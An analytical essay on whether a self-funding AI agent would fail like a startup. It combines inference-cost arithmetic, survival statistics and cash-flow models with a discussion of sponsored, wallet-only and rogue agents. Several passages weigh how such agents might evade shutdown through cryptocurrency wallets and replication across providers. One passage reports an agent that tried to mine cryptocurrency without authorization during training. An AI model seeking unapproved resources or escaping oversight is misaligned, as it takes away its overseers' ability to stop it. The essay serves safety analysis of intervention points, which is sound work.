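# Would an AI agent trying to support itself fail in the same ways as a startup?

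## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a bank account. Some agents now sell goods and services for real money, usually for a company that pays their bills. An agent that earned enough to pay those bills itself could keep running without anyone's backing, and some researchers treat that as a threshold to watch for. Startups face a similar task, and many close within a few years. It is an open question whether an agent trying to support itself would meet the same obstacles that close startups, and whether those obstacles would give people predictable chances to stop it.

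A trial at the end of November 2026 came close to testing this question directly. Andon Labs, a company that measures AI models by letting them run businesses, had three leading models start five businesses each (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). Each business began with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card processing through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email, and the rules barred human help.

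Suppose one such agent also pays for its own computing. Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and they charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). The bill is called the inference cost. CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026) lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, against $0.20 and $1.20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. If the agent reads 20 million tokens a day and writes one million, it owes $100 a day for Opus or $5.20 for Luna. Its runway is how long its cash lasts at the present rate of loss. With $1,000, no sales and no other bills, that is ten days with Opus or about 190 with Luna, though the cheaper model may also be worse at finding customers. Real bills also depend on retries, the length of the output and how much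 of the input the provider has already processed and stored, according to CodeReport Global.

The daily volumes in that example are invented, but a simulation gives some idea of how much text a model can generate while running a small business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the site. Each run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens. At the Opus 5.5 price, the output alone would cost $1,200 to $2,000, compared with $730 for the site. With no sales, $500 would cover the site fee for 250 days. If the model also had to pay for its output tokens, spread evenly over the year, the money would last about 67 to 95 days.

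### Economic self-sufficiency

An agent is economically self-sufficient when its own income covers all it needs to keep running, with no human subsidy. Over some period, say a month, this means:

income ≥ inference + hosting + tools + advertising + fees + losses

The inequality adapts one from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that could sustain themselves without human involvement. The paper's version counts inference, outside tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. It has no separate term for advertising or refunds, which a business selling to the public can hardly avoid.

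Income here means what customers pay, less what the agent pays suppliers for any goods it resells. Starting capital and top-ups from the developer do not count, since both are subsidies. Inference costs grow with the amount of work the agent attempts, including unpaid work such as a proposal that a client turns down. Hosting costs cover the server where the agent's program runs and keeps its records. They are small for an agent that buys inference from a provider and large for one that runs its own copy of a downloadable model, because that requires rented graphics processors. Tools are the other services the agent buys, such as a phone line or a data source.

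A business with no reputation usually has to pay for advertising before its first sale, because it has few other ways to find buyers. Fees include charges from card processors, marketplaces and cryptocurrency networks, as well as taxes if the business is lawful. Losses include refunds, fraud, bad purchases and failed attempts. A physical shop also has rent and wages among its costs.

Reports of agents making money often give revenue but not operating cost. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a cost of about $1 an hour to run MiniMax M2.5, a low-priced model. If the blogging agent had run around the clock at that rate, inference would have cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. Qu and colleagues also say the field has no thorough benchmark that measures revenue and operating cost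 together.

Qu and colleagues state their inequality in terms of expected revenue, an average over what might happen. An agent could satisfy it and still close after one bad fortnight, or because its money is tied up between paying suppliers and collecting from customers (its working capital). They also argue that an agent need not support itself continuously or in every kind of work. It might be profitable in one narrow line of work, or run only when there is work to do. This is a good reason not to read too much into any single failed shop, though an agent that pauses still needs its accounts and stored files to be there when it resumes.

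### Sponsored agents, wallet-only agents and rogue agents

Discussions of self-supporting AI often run together three situations that differ in who controls the agent and how it pays.

A sponsored agent has a person or company that holds its accounts and contracts and bears the legal liability. One example is Luna, an AI agent that manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease and gave Luna a corporate credit card, according to press reports in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them, as Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Sponsorship is a legal arrangement, separate from who pays. A sponsored agent could earn a steady surplus, and so be economically self-sufficient, while its sponsor could still shut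 it down in an afternoon by revoking its passwords.

A wallet-only agent has no bank account and pays from a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend from it without an identity check, and Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable such a wallet at the network level. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents without financial autonomy stay dependent on human sponsors, and its design includes software contracts that divide an agent's income among its costs and hold back a minimum reserve. Conway Research has published an agent along these lines, the Automaton, with the slogan "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, the program checks its balance as it works, spends less when the balance is low and halts at zero. Bankless finds it "somewhat concerning" that the agent is designed to survive rather than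 to complete a task.

An agent with its own wallet still needs a computer to run on. Qu and colleagues say that a self-funding agent's weak point is its host, or any account that requires proof of identity, because whoever runs the server can switch the agent off regardless of its balance. Conway Research advertises an agent with no human operator, but the Automaton's creator, who goes by Sigil, also reported buying more servers to house such agents, so somebody still owns the machines.

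A rogue agent runs without the permission or control of any responsible person. It might use a wallet, or a bank account in a stolen name. A wallet-only agent is not rogue while someone answers for it and can stop it, but it becomes rogue if that person abandons it or loses control. The closest example among recent reports is only partial. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) says that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found an agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without authorization during training. The agent was seeking a source of money that nobody had approved, which is part of what people fear. Supporting itself on someone else's servers, month after month, would be much harder.

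These differences limit what the trials can prove. A sponsored agent starts with a legal name and a working bank account, so its results are much better evidence about finding customers and controlling costs than about getting access to banks and servers. A rogue agent would have more trouble getting that access. It could also satisfy the inequality in a way no honest business can, by not paying for some of what it uses, such as stolen computing.

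### Where the question comes from

Andon Labs explained its motive in a September 2026 post entitled "Why we built Pion". Pion is the platform on which it runs its AI businesses, and the company was opening it to outsiders through a waiting list. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the post, the company had spent about two years asking when AI systems would be able to acquire resources in the real world by themselves. The first version of its vending simulation grew out of tests for dangerous capabilities, which also include disabling safeguards and large-scale phishing. Of these capabilities, the company worried most about the ability to gather resources by running a business.

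In the same post, Andon Labs expects autonomous businesses to make goods and services cheaper and to create new kinds of business, provided that humans supervise them and the model behaves well. It also warns that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could spend the earnings on its own goals. The company concedes that large numbers of neglected AI businesses would cause more accidents, and it wants strong automated monitoring in place first. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) on a small network of vending machines already listed deception, power-seeking and scamming customers among the behaviors to look for.

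Others share some of these hopes and fears. Anthropic, which let Andon Labs install an AI-run shop in its office, described the shop as a preliminary test of the ability to "manage and acquire economic resources", and said success could create new business models but also raise a question about lost jobs. Y Combinator, a startup investor, is blunter on its *NanoCorp* page, which profiles one of its companies. NanoCorp offers a business from a single prompt, run by an agent that maximizes revenue while trying to avoid bankruptcy. *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, from the Swiss business school IMD, is more fearful. It likens a company without staff to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences. The comparison is about what such a company would do with power, and leaves open whether it could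 stay in business long enough to gain any.

Andon Labs has a stake in the success of AI-run companies. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, it says that it launches and scales "autonomous organizations" and calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told an audience of executives in June 2026 that established companies should fear new rivals with "no humans in them at all", as Lichtenberg reported, and advised them to let an AI run a shadow copy of their own company. The company's forecasts therefore deserve some skepticism. Its measurements deserve less, because many of them are unflattering to its product. For example, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' page on the November trial, shows that all fifteen businesses lost money.

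The question also comes from an evolutionary argument. An agent that earns more than it spends can survive, and it can use the surplus to pay for a copy of itself and pass on whatever it has learned about finding work or saving tokens. The copies will differ, and those with more profitable methods will make more copies, so methods will spread according to how much they earn, including fraud if it is profitable. Nobody has to intend any of this after the first launch. People who find the argument persuasive tend to think an agent will eventually earn more than it spends, because models keep improving and prices keep falling.

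All the later steps depend on the first, though, which is more complicated than it looks. An agent that makes a profit on one job may still lose money over a year. Copies that compete for the same customers also push down the price of their own work, so a method that supports one agent may not support a thousand. Human founders know both problems well, which is why startups are a useful comparison.

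### The startup comparison as an argument

Set out in full, the comparison has four premises:

1. Young firms fail often.
2. They fail at recognizable stages.
3. The causes of those failures also apply to AI agents.
4. Each stage involves some party able to intervene.

If all four hold, an agent trying to support itself will probably fail, and on the way it will pass through intervention points, which are steps where outsiders could have stopped it. At each one, the agent needs the consent or service of another party, who could refuse, delay or report it. Examples are opening a bank account and renting a server.

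Official records of when firms open and close are relevant to the first premise and part of the second. Cash flow models are also relevant to the second, because they explain why a firm can run out of money at a particular moment even while its sales are growing. Neither kind of evidence involves AI.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Simulated businesses, real shops and short trials with real money all test it, and the obvious reasons to doubt it are that an agent draws no salary, works at machine speed and can copy itself. An agent may also fail in ways that a startup would not. Lichtenberg reported that when about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs purchasing agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. An overworked human assistant might make the same mistakes, but a hundred copies of one model would tend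 to make them together, unlike a hundred human assistants. This is called correlated failure.

Studies of banks, platforms and computing providers are relevant to the fourth premise, as are tests of whether agents can steal resources or replicate without help. Qu and colleagues doubt that central control would be enough, arguing that an agent can spread across providers and countries, so control affects how common such agents are but not whether they exist. They consider an agent persistent if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. But each new copy needs a server and a way to pay for it, so a provider that refuses service reduces the rate of new copies as well as increasing the rate of shutdowns. Whether a provider refuses service largely depends on whether it can tell that the customer is an agent and whether it has any reason to turn away a customer who pays on time.

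The third and fourth premises can also fail separately. If agents avoid the usual causes of business failure but still need banks and hosts, outsiders can still intervene, though they can no longer count on most agents going broke unaided. If agents are subject to those causes but don't need banks and hosts, most go broke and nobody can stop the few that survive. Those few matter more than the few surviving human firms would, because a successful agent can copy itself and a human founder can't.

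## Survival and growth in records of human firms

The startup comparison assumes that young firms fail often and at recognizable stages. US government records confirm that young firms close often, though far fewer close within a year than the nine in ten of popular belief. The claim about stages is harder to check because the records contain the dates of closures but few of the reasons.

### How often young firms close

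The newest official figures, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, run to March 2025. LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, an analysis of these figures by a loan-comparison company, reports that 22.1% of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2024 had closed a year later. The share was 48.6% for businesses that opened five years before March 2025 and 65.3% for those that opened ten years before. *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) gives the matching one-year survival rate of 77.9%, which is slightly lower than the year before and lower than before the pandemic.

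Each of these percentages describes a different group of businesses, so subtracting one from another would mix their histories. Yearly hazard rates, meaning the chance that a firm still operating at the start of a year closes during it, are easier to work out from a single group followed over time (a cohort). The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published yearly figures for businesses that opened in March 2013. Of every 100, 79.6 were still open after one year and 68.9 after two. The hazard rate for the second year is the number that closed during the year divided by the number open at its start:

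(79.6 − 68.9) ÷ 79.6 = 13.4%

The closure rate for each of the ten years is the number of businesses that closed that year divided by the number still open when it began. Dividing the second year's closures by the original 100 businesses would give 10.7%, which understates the risk to a business that has already lasted a year.

| Year of operation | Open at start (%) | Open at end (%) | Hazard rate (%) |
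|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 61.4 | 55.3 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 50.6 | 46.7 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 42.8 | 39.9 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 37.6 | 34.7 | 7.7 |

The rate more than halves by the fourth year and then declines slowly, with a few bumps. The bumps may mean little, because data from a single cohort can't separate the effect of age from that of the economy. Longer records show the same decline. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports that 69.5% of businesses that reach five years also reach ten, and 76.1% of those that reach ten also reach fifteen. That means about 7.0% close each year between years five and ten, and about 5.3% between years ten and fifteen. Even much older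 businesses continue to close. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* lists 106,785 survivors of the 1994 cohort in March 2016 and 102,360 a year later, so 4.1% closed in the cohort's 23rd year.

At these rates, few new firms would close in the time that most experiments on AI businesses last. If first-year closures came at an even pace, about 0.2% of ordinary new firms would close in any 77 hours, the length of Andon Labs' trial of fifteen AI businesses in November 2026. Fifteen human startups would very probably all have survived that long, so such a short trial can measure losses but not survival.

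Survival also varies by industry. An agent would most easily sell something digital, but in LendingTree's figures the information industry, which includes publishing and data processing, lost 28.4% of its new businesses in their first year and 54.3% within five. Retail lost 15.6% in the first year, and hotels and restaurants lost 14.7%. Matt Schulz, LendingTree's consumer finance analyst, attributes the difference to competition. He argues that information businesses are cheap to start, so the field is crowded, and that it is often unclear how to turn visitors into revenue. If he is right, an agent selling digital work would face many rivals drawn by the same low startup costs.

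The official tables count establishments, which are usually single physical locations, so a chain that closes one shop adds a closure to the tables while the company carries on. This causes little distortion, since Fairlie notes that early survival rates for establishments and for whole firms have historically been very similar. Defining entry and exit by employment causes more distortion. An establishment's age runs from the first quarter in which it reports any employment (Grimoldby, 2026, *The Age of Oregon’s Private Business Establishments*), and it exits when it goes from at least one employee to none and then stays closed for at least a year (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2019). Counting temporary and seasonal shutdowns as well would roughly double the number of exits. A business that never hires anyone never enters the tables, so an agent with no payroll would be missing from them.

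### Businesses without employees

Most American businesses are missing from these records too. The SBA Office of Advocacy counts 29.8 million small firms without employees, 82.3% of the total. Many consist of one person selling services or goods, so they resemble a single agent more closely than a restaurant with ten staff does.

*The Promise and Peril of Entrepreneurship* (Fairlie, Kroff and colleagues, 2022) uses linked income and payroll filings to follow every US business started between 1995 and 2011, with or without employees, for its first seven years. An average of 4.1 million businesses started each year, and nearly 3.7 million of them had no employees. The survival rate was 59% after one year, 47% after two years and 33% after five.

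Turning those figures into hazard rates shows where the extra closures occur.

| Period | All startups (%) | Employers, 2013 cohort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 41.0 | 20.4 |
| Year 2 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| Years 3 to 5, yearly average | 11.1 | 9.8 |

In the first year, the risk of closing is twice as high for all startups as for employers, but from the third year on the two risks are close. About one in ten businesses in the column for all startups began with employees. If those closed at the usual 20% rate, about 43% of the businesses without employees closed in their first year.

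Part of the gap arises because a business that starts without employees enters the official employer data as new only when it first hires. Fairlie and colleagues give the example of a business that starts in 2001 and hires its first employee in 2004. It appears in the data as a new business in 2004, after it has survived the years when it was most likely to fail. About a fifth of firms hiring their first employee had earlier operated without employees.

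Another part comes from very informal businesses. When Fairlie and colleagues left out sole proprietors without an employer identification number, a tax number the government issues to businesses, survival rose to 64% after two years and 45% after five, much closer to the employer figures of 68.9% and 50.6%. The right comparison for an agent therefore depends on how it operates. A sponsored agent with a registered company and a bank account resembles the more formal group, while an agent that takes odd jobs and collects payment in a cryptocurrency wallet is more like the excluded sole proprietors.

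People start and stop one-person businesses easily. *The Nonemployer Start-up Puzzle*, by Acs, Headd and Agwara, reports a startup rate of 35% for firms without employees, compared with 13% for employers. The number of firms without employees grew by less than 3% a year between 1997 and 2022, so nearly as many must have left each year as arrived. These firms are also small. According to the same paper, they make up three-quarters of all businesses but only 3% of receipts. They may also be more likely to fail in a crisis. In Census Bureau data from the first year of the pandemic, survival dropped sharply among startups without employees but stayed roughly constant among employers.

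Low revenue is less of a problem for an agent than for a person. A business that earns $3,000 a year can't support its owner, but it could cover the year of inference in the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna example, about $1,900. Many of the human businesses that closed for lack of income might have earned enough to keep a cheap agent running, if its other costs were very low.

### Closure and failure

A business can close without having failed. Its owner may have retired, finished a contract or taken a better job. In 1996 the US Census Bureau surveyed owners of businesses started between 1989 and 1992. Of the owners who had since closed their business, 29.1% said it was successful when they decided to stop.

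Whether owners considered their closed business a success varied with the kind of business. Owners who started with no capital were unusually likely to close, but 40.6% of those who closed described the business as successful, perhaps because they had expected little of it or had only one job to do. Among retailers that closed, the share was 13.5%. The traits associated with survival also differed from those associated with a successful closure. For example, businesses with employees were much more likely to survive, but those that closed were about as likely to be called successful as those without employees.

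The 29.1% warrants some caution because owners were judging their own work after the fact, and many owners of closed businesses could not be found or did not reply. Official records show that, among employers, 45% of firms whose owners did not respond lasted four years, compared with 75% of firms whose owners did. An owner who went bankrupt may well be harder to find, and less willing to fill in a form, than one who retired.

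*Death is not a success*, an article in the *International Small Business Journal*, disputes this view. It argues that most exits are unsuccessful, and that researchers who describe them as voluntary liquidations or learning opportunities are repackaging failures as successes. The survey figure is compatible with the claim that most exits are unsuccessful, since owners themselves described about seven in ten closures that way. The disagreement is mostly about how to regard the other three in ten.

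Businesses run by agents should close somewhat less often than those run by people, because an agent that does bookkeeping, for example, won't retire or be offered a salaried job. Its sponsor might still close a profitable business to use the money or computing elsewhere.

Survival is also a poor measure of economic self-sufficiency, because a human business can stay open without covering its costs if its owner puts in savings or works for less than they could earn elsewhere. Many businesses would have run at a loss for years if they had paid their owners a normal wage. The 50.6% of employers that lasted five years therefore include some that were subsidized by their owners, but closure data don't show how many.

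### Three explanations for early closures

In all of these records, the hazard rate falls with age. Social scientists have proposed several reasons for this, and the reasons have different implications for agents.

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the "liability of newness", the idea that an organization's risk of closing is highest at the start and falls as it builds routines and relationships. People in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles, and they waste time and quarrel while working out who does what. They also have to rely on strangers. Customers and suppliers have settled relationships with older competitors and little reason to switch.

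Much of the internal part of Stinchcombe's account would not apply to an AI agent, which can begin with instructions and records from an earlier business and doesn't need months to get used to its colleagues. The external part would apply in full, because a new agent has no reviews, repeat customers or credit history, and it may face additional suspicion once people realize it is an AI. On this account, an agent's prospects should improve if it keeps the same name, accounts and customers for a long time, and worsen each time it has to start again under a new identity, which a rogue agent might have to do often.

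In 1990, Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler found a different pattern in records of West German firms. The risk of closing was low at first, rose to a peak and then declined, which they called the "liability of adolescence". New firms start with some money and goodwill, and their founders want to give the idea a fair trial, so few close immediately. Closures become common when the initial resources run out or the evidence becomes too discouraging to ignore. Firms that start with more resources reach the peak later.

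An agent would also have this kind of protected period, lasting roughly until its cash ran out. If a thousand agents with the same cash and bills began on the same day and sold nothing, hardly any would close for a while, and then a great many would close together. Observers could learn very little about an agent's business from its survival through the first weeks, especially if a sponsor was paying for the computing.

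It is unclear whether American firms show the same delay. Annual figures would hide a peak in, say, the ninth month. Knaup (2004), in *Characteristics of Survival*, used quarterly data on establishments that opened in the spring of 1998 and found that 13% had closed within six months and about 40% within two years. If the later closures are spread evenly, they amount to a hazard rate of about 11.6% per half-year, which makes the first six months the worst, but only slightly. The data also begin only when a business first has employees. They would miss an earlier period of few closures among owners working alone, so Knaup's result doesn't rule out a delay.

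In 1982, the economist Boyan Jovanovic offered a third explanation, a model in which each firm has a fixed level of efficiency that its owner doesn't know. Each period's results depend on both efficiency and luck. The owner revises an estimate of the firm's efficiency as results come in, expands if they are good, and closes the firm when its prospects look worse than what the owner could earn doing something else.

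A simplified version shows how the learning works. Suppose that an agent expects a new business to make $10 a week on average, that the true averages of such businesses typically differ from this by $20 (one standard deviation), and that luck moves any single week's result by $60 (also one standard deviation). After *n* weeks, its best estimate is

estimate = (1 − *w*) × $10 + *w* × average result so far, where *w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + 9)

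The 9 is 60 squared divided by 20 squared, so it is larger when luck matters more. If the business loses an average of $30 a week, then after three weeks *w* is one quarter and the estimate is zero. After nine weeks *w* is one half and the estimate is a loss of $10 a week. An owner might reasonably continue even then, because the business might be better than it looks, and closing would mean never finding out. Young firms close more often in this model because many of their owners are just learning that their firms are bad at what they do.

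Selection of this kind can lower a group's hazard rate even when no firm in it improves. Suppose that half of all new firms have a 30% chance of closing each year, the other half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, 17.5% of the group closes. By the start of the sixth year, most of the weaker firms have closed, and the group's hazard rate is about 9.5%. Someone who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that individual firms become safer as they age.

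If Stinchcombe is right, surviving a year makes an agent more likely to keep surviving. In Jovanovic's model, the agent was probably good from the start, and its survival only revealed that. His model also assumes that each firm has its own level of efficiency, so a few of a thousand startups will turn out to be excellent. A thousand copies of one AI model with the same business plan would be about equally efficient. They might all be good, but if they are bad, starting more of them won't produce the few excellent firms that a thousand human founders would.

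The survival tables don't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them allow for a hazard rate that falls after the first year or so. The explanations can also all be true at once, since a firm can be unknown to its customers, protected for a time by its savings, and still unsure whether its product is any good.

### The dangers of growing too fast

A firm that survives its first months may be tempted to expand, which has its own risks. The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that the capacity of a firm's managers limits how fast it can grow. People who know the firm and are used to working together have to plan and supervise its expansion. Newly hired managers don't have that experience, and the existing managers have to take time from other work to train them.

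Suppose a company has ten managers, and running the present business takes 80% of their time. That leaves two managers' worth of time for expansion. If bringing in each new manager takes half a year of one manager's time, the company can add four a year and so grow by about 40%. If it adds eight, either the training or the existing business will suffer. Penrose thought that the limit recedes once the newcomers have settled in, because they free up time for the next expansion.

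An agent that can copy itself avoids much of Penrose's limit, since a copy needs no training in the methods the original uses. The copy still needs to know what the business has promised each customer, and many copies would have to coordinate their work. The limit also concerns only the supply of management, not demand, so a firm that can expand instantly may only make unwanted products sooner.

That is roughly what people in the startup world call premature scaling. The best-known figures on it come from Startup Genome, a research project that in 2011 analyzed survey answers from more than 3,200 internet startups. It rated each company's progress with its customers, product, team, business model and finances, and classed a company as scaling prematurely if any of the other four had run ahead of its progress with customers, for example if it had hired a large sales team before finding a reliable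 group of buyers. The project concluded that premature scaling explained 74% of failures among high-growth internet startups, and that 93% of companies that scaled prematurely never reached $100,000 in monthly revenue.

Investors still repeat these numbers. CRV's *How to Scale a Startup*, a guide from a venture capital firm, calls premature scaling "the single most validated cause of startup death in the research". The study is too weak to support that. Its data came from founders who chose to fill in a questionnaire and reported their own companies' progress. Its definition of premature scaling also largely explains the result. A company counts as scaling prematurely when it has too few customers for its size, and such companies would be expected to have low revenue. A company with an unpopular product would also fit the definition, even if it had grown at a sensible pace.

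Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, had a better way of dating expansion. Companies don't announce when they start to scale, so Lee and Kim used a startup's first job advertisement for a manager or salesperson as the starting date. Startups typically hire for these roles when they begin to expand. The data consisted of 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 US startups founded after 2010, according to the Strategic Management Society (2024), whose journal published the study.

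Lee and Kim compared imitation risk, the chance that a competitor copies a startup's idea while the startup waits to expand, with commitment risk, the chance that a startup expands early and commits its money to an idea that turns out to be wrong. Commitment risk appeared to matter more. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported that startups that scaled within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 of the startups that scaled later failed over some period, 36 to 42 in 100 of those that scaled early would fail.

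This is stronger evidence than the Startup Genome survey. The postings were made before anyone knew how each company would fare, and they show when it began to expand without relying on a founder's memory or interpretation. The measure of scaling is also separate from the measure of success, so the result could have gone the other way. It is still a correlation, and companies that expand early may have more impatient investors or operate in riskier markets. The postings also miss managers hired without advertising. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that he had followed his own investors' advice to move fast, and that it led to his company's demise.

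Startups that scaled early were less likely to have run A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different customers and compares the results. This suggests that they failed partly because they didn't yet know what their customers wanted, and not only because their managers were overstretched. An agent can make the same mistake without hiring a sales manager, by buying a lot of advertising or stock, or by starting fifty copies of a business that has made three sales.

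### Founders' own explanations

Official records don't include motives, so people who want to know why startups close often turn to founders' own accounts, known as post-mortems. CB Insights, a market research company, has collected these for years. Its 2021 edition drew on more than 100 of them and counted how often each reason came up:

| Reason | Share of post-mortems (%) |
|---|---|
| Ran out of cash or failed to raise more | 38 |
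| No market need | 35 |
| Outcompeted | 20 |
| Flawed business model | 19 |
| Regulatory or legal challenges | 18 |
| Pricing or cost problems | 15 |
| Wrong team | 14 |
| Badly timed product | 10 |
| Poor product | 8 |
| Disagreement among team or investors | 7 |
| Change of direction that went badly | 6 |
| Burnout or lack of passion | 5 |

The percentages add up to 195, so founders gave about two reasons each on average. The most common reason, running out of cash, explains the least, because almost any company that closes against its will has done so. It is more useful to know why money stopped coming in. Sometimes the cause is late payments or bad luck, but a list like this doesn't show which cases those are.

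A more serious flaw is that the list includes only companies that closed. To tell whether a problem causes failure, we need to know how common it is among companies that survived. Plenty of successful startups also had the wrong team at first, or a product that few people wanted. If 35% of survivors had at some point made something with no market, the same figure among the failures would not be evidence that this caused them to fail. The sample also leans toward startups with outside investors and founders who like to write in public, so it is a poor guide to one-person businesses. Founders may also blame the market because that is easier than blaming themselves.

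### Which causes depend on people

Some of these causes arise only in firms with human staff or founders, others would affect any business that has to find customers, and several are a mix of both.

| Cause | What depends on people | What an agent would still face |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | Learning roles, building trust within a team | Strangers' reluctance to buy, lend or supply |
| Exhausted starting resources | Founders' patience and personal savings | Bills that continue while sales are low |
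| Selection | Better job offers for the owner | Not knowing whether the business is any good |
| Rapid growth | Training new managers | Spending before demand is clear |
| Team problems | Quarrels, burnout, bad hires | Little, unless it employs people |
| Weak demand and competition | Little | Nearly all of it |

As a rough guide, human problems (the wrong team, disagreements and burnout) account for 26 of the 195 points in the CB Insights list of post-mortems, or about 13%. Product and market problems (no need for the product, competition, the business model, prices, timing and quality) account for 107 points, or 55%. Most of the rest is cash and legal trouble, which an agent would not obviously handle better than a person. If founders tend to blame the market, the human share should be larger than 13%, but it would have to be several times larger before removing human problems would make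 most startups viable.

The records of human firms also reflect some advantages that an agent would lack. Founders lend their companies money, work for months without pay and ask their friends to be the first customers. Such help can keep a shop with no sales open for a long time, whereas an agent that pays for its own computing must pay for every hour it spends looking for a buyer.

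## Why profitable firms run out of cash

Running out of cash was the most common reason for closing in founders' post-mortems. Many of those companies were presumably losing money on their sales or had no sales. But a firm can also run out of cash while making a profit on every sale, because its bills often come due before its customers pay, and growth widens the gap. *How Fast Can Your Company Afford to Grow?* (Churchill and Mullins, 2001) warned managers that a thriving company can go out of business this way. The danger is greater for an agent that starts with $1,000 and pays for its tokens as it uses them.

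### The cash conversion cycle

The cash conversion cycle is the number of days between a firm's payment for its inputs and the arrival of its customers' money:

cycle = days goods spend in stock + days customers take to pay − days the firm takes to pay suppliers

Farm Credit Canada, a lender to farms and food businesses, describes a firm that holds three months of stock, waits 60 days for its customers to pay and pays its suppliers after 15 days. Its cash cycle, the time between paying suppliers and being paid by customers, is 90 + 60 − 15 = 135 days. Paying suppliers later is in effect borrowing from them, and the American Bankruptcy Institute notes that it leaves a firm with more cash available. But according to Farm Credit Canada, suppliers press young firms to pay quickly, while customers want long credit.

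An agent that sells digital work has no stock. Suppose that it cleans up spreadsheets for $100 an order. Each order costs $60 in tokens and advertising, which the agent pays at once, and its card processor passes on the $100 after 14 days. If the agent takes five orders a day, then before the first payment arrives it will have spent

5 orders × $60 × 14 days = $4,200

With only $1,000, the agent can afford 1,000 ÷ (60 × 14), or about 1.2 orders a day. If it takes five a day anyway, it will have $40 left on the fourth day, after 16 orders, which is too little to fill a seventeenth. Its accounts will show a profit of $640 and its customers will have paid $1,600, but none of that money arrives until the fifteenth day.

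These figures leave out costs that don't depend on the number of orders. If the agent also spends $5.20 a day on finding work and keeping records (the daily bill for GPT-5.6 Luna in the earlier example), that takes $73 out of the $1,000 over 14 days and leaves enough for 1.1 orders a day. With Claude Opus 5.5, at $100 a day, the agent would need 2.5 orders a day to break even, and $3,500 to cover its costs at that rate until the first payment.

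### How fast a firm can grow on its own money

Churchill and Mullins worked out how fast a firm can grow without borrowing or finding new investors, which they called the self-financeable growth rate. For each cash cycle, it is

growth = cash that a dollar of sales generates ÷ cash that a dollar of sales ties up

*Business Growth and Liquidity* (Carlson, 2018), a financial adviser's blog post, applies the method to an imaginary professional services firm. Each dollar of sales generates 5 cents of cash and ties up 48 cents, so the firm can fund growth of about 10.4% per cycle from its own cash. A cycle lasts 166 days, so the firm completes 2.2 cycles a year and can grow by about 23% annually. If its sales grow by 30% in a year, it will run short of cash even though nothing has gone wrong with its product, prices or costs.

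The agent's business is much more favorable. A dollar of sales generates 40 cents and ties up 60, so the agent can grow by 67% every 14 days if it puts every payment into new orders:

| Fortnight | Cash available for orders | Orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 1.2 |
| 2 | $1,667 | 2.0 |
| 3 | $2,778 | 3.3 |
| 4 | $4,630 | 5.5 |

The same business that stalls on its fourth day when it takes five orders a day could therefore handle more than five a day after six weeks if it started slowly.

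This depends heavily on the margin. If each order cost $95 instead of $60, the $1,000 would support 0.75 orders a day, and the agent would need about 17 months to reach five a day. It also depends on finding more buyers at the same advertising cost, which usually gets harder once a business has reached the people most interested in its product.

Carlson's post began with a conversation about an IT consulting firm whose owner faced a similar choice between large projects that would pay late and small ones that would pay less but sooner. For a business short of cash, the small projects can be much better. Suppose the agent could also sell its $60 of work for $80 to customers who pay in two days. It would make half as much on each order, but it could reuse the money seven times in two weeks. If it found enough of these customers, its $1,000 would grow to about $7,500 in that time, compared with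 $1,667 from the customers who pay $100.

### Late payouts, reserves and refunds

A card processor may have to cover a customer's refund if the merchant has disappeared or has no money. Processors therefore tend to be more cautious with new merchants, and may pay them more slowly or hold back part of each sale for some months as a reserve. The terms in the table below are illustrative.

| Terms | Cash needed for five orders a day | Orders a day on $1,000 | Growth the agent can fund |
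|---|---|---|---|
| Payout after 2 days | $600 | 8.3 | 67% every 2 days |
| Payout after 14 days | $4,200 | 1.2 | 67% every 14 days |
| Payout after 28 days | $8,400 | 0.6 | 67% every 28 days |
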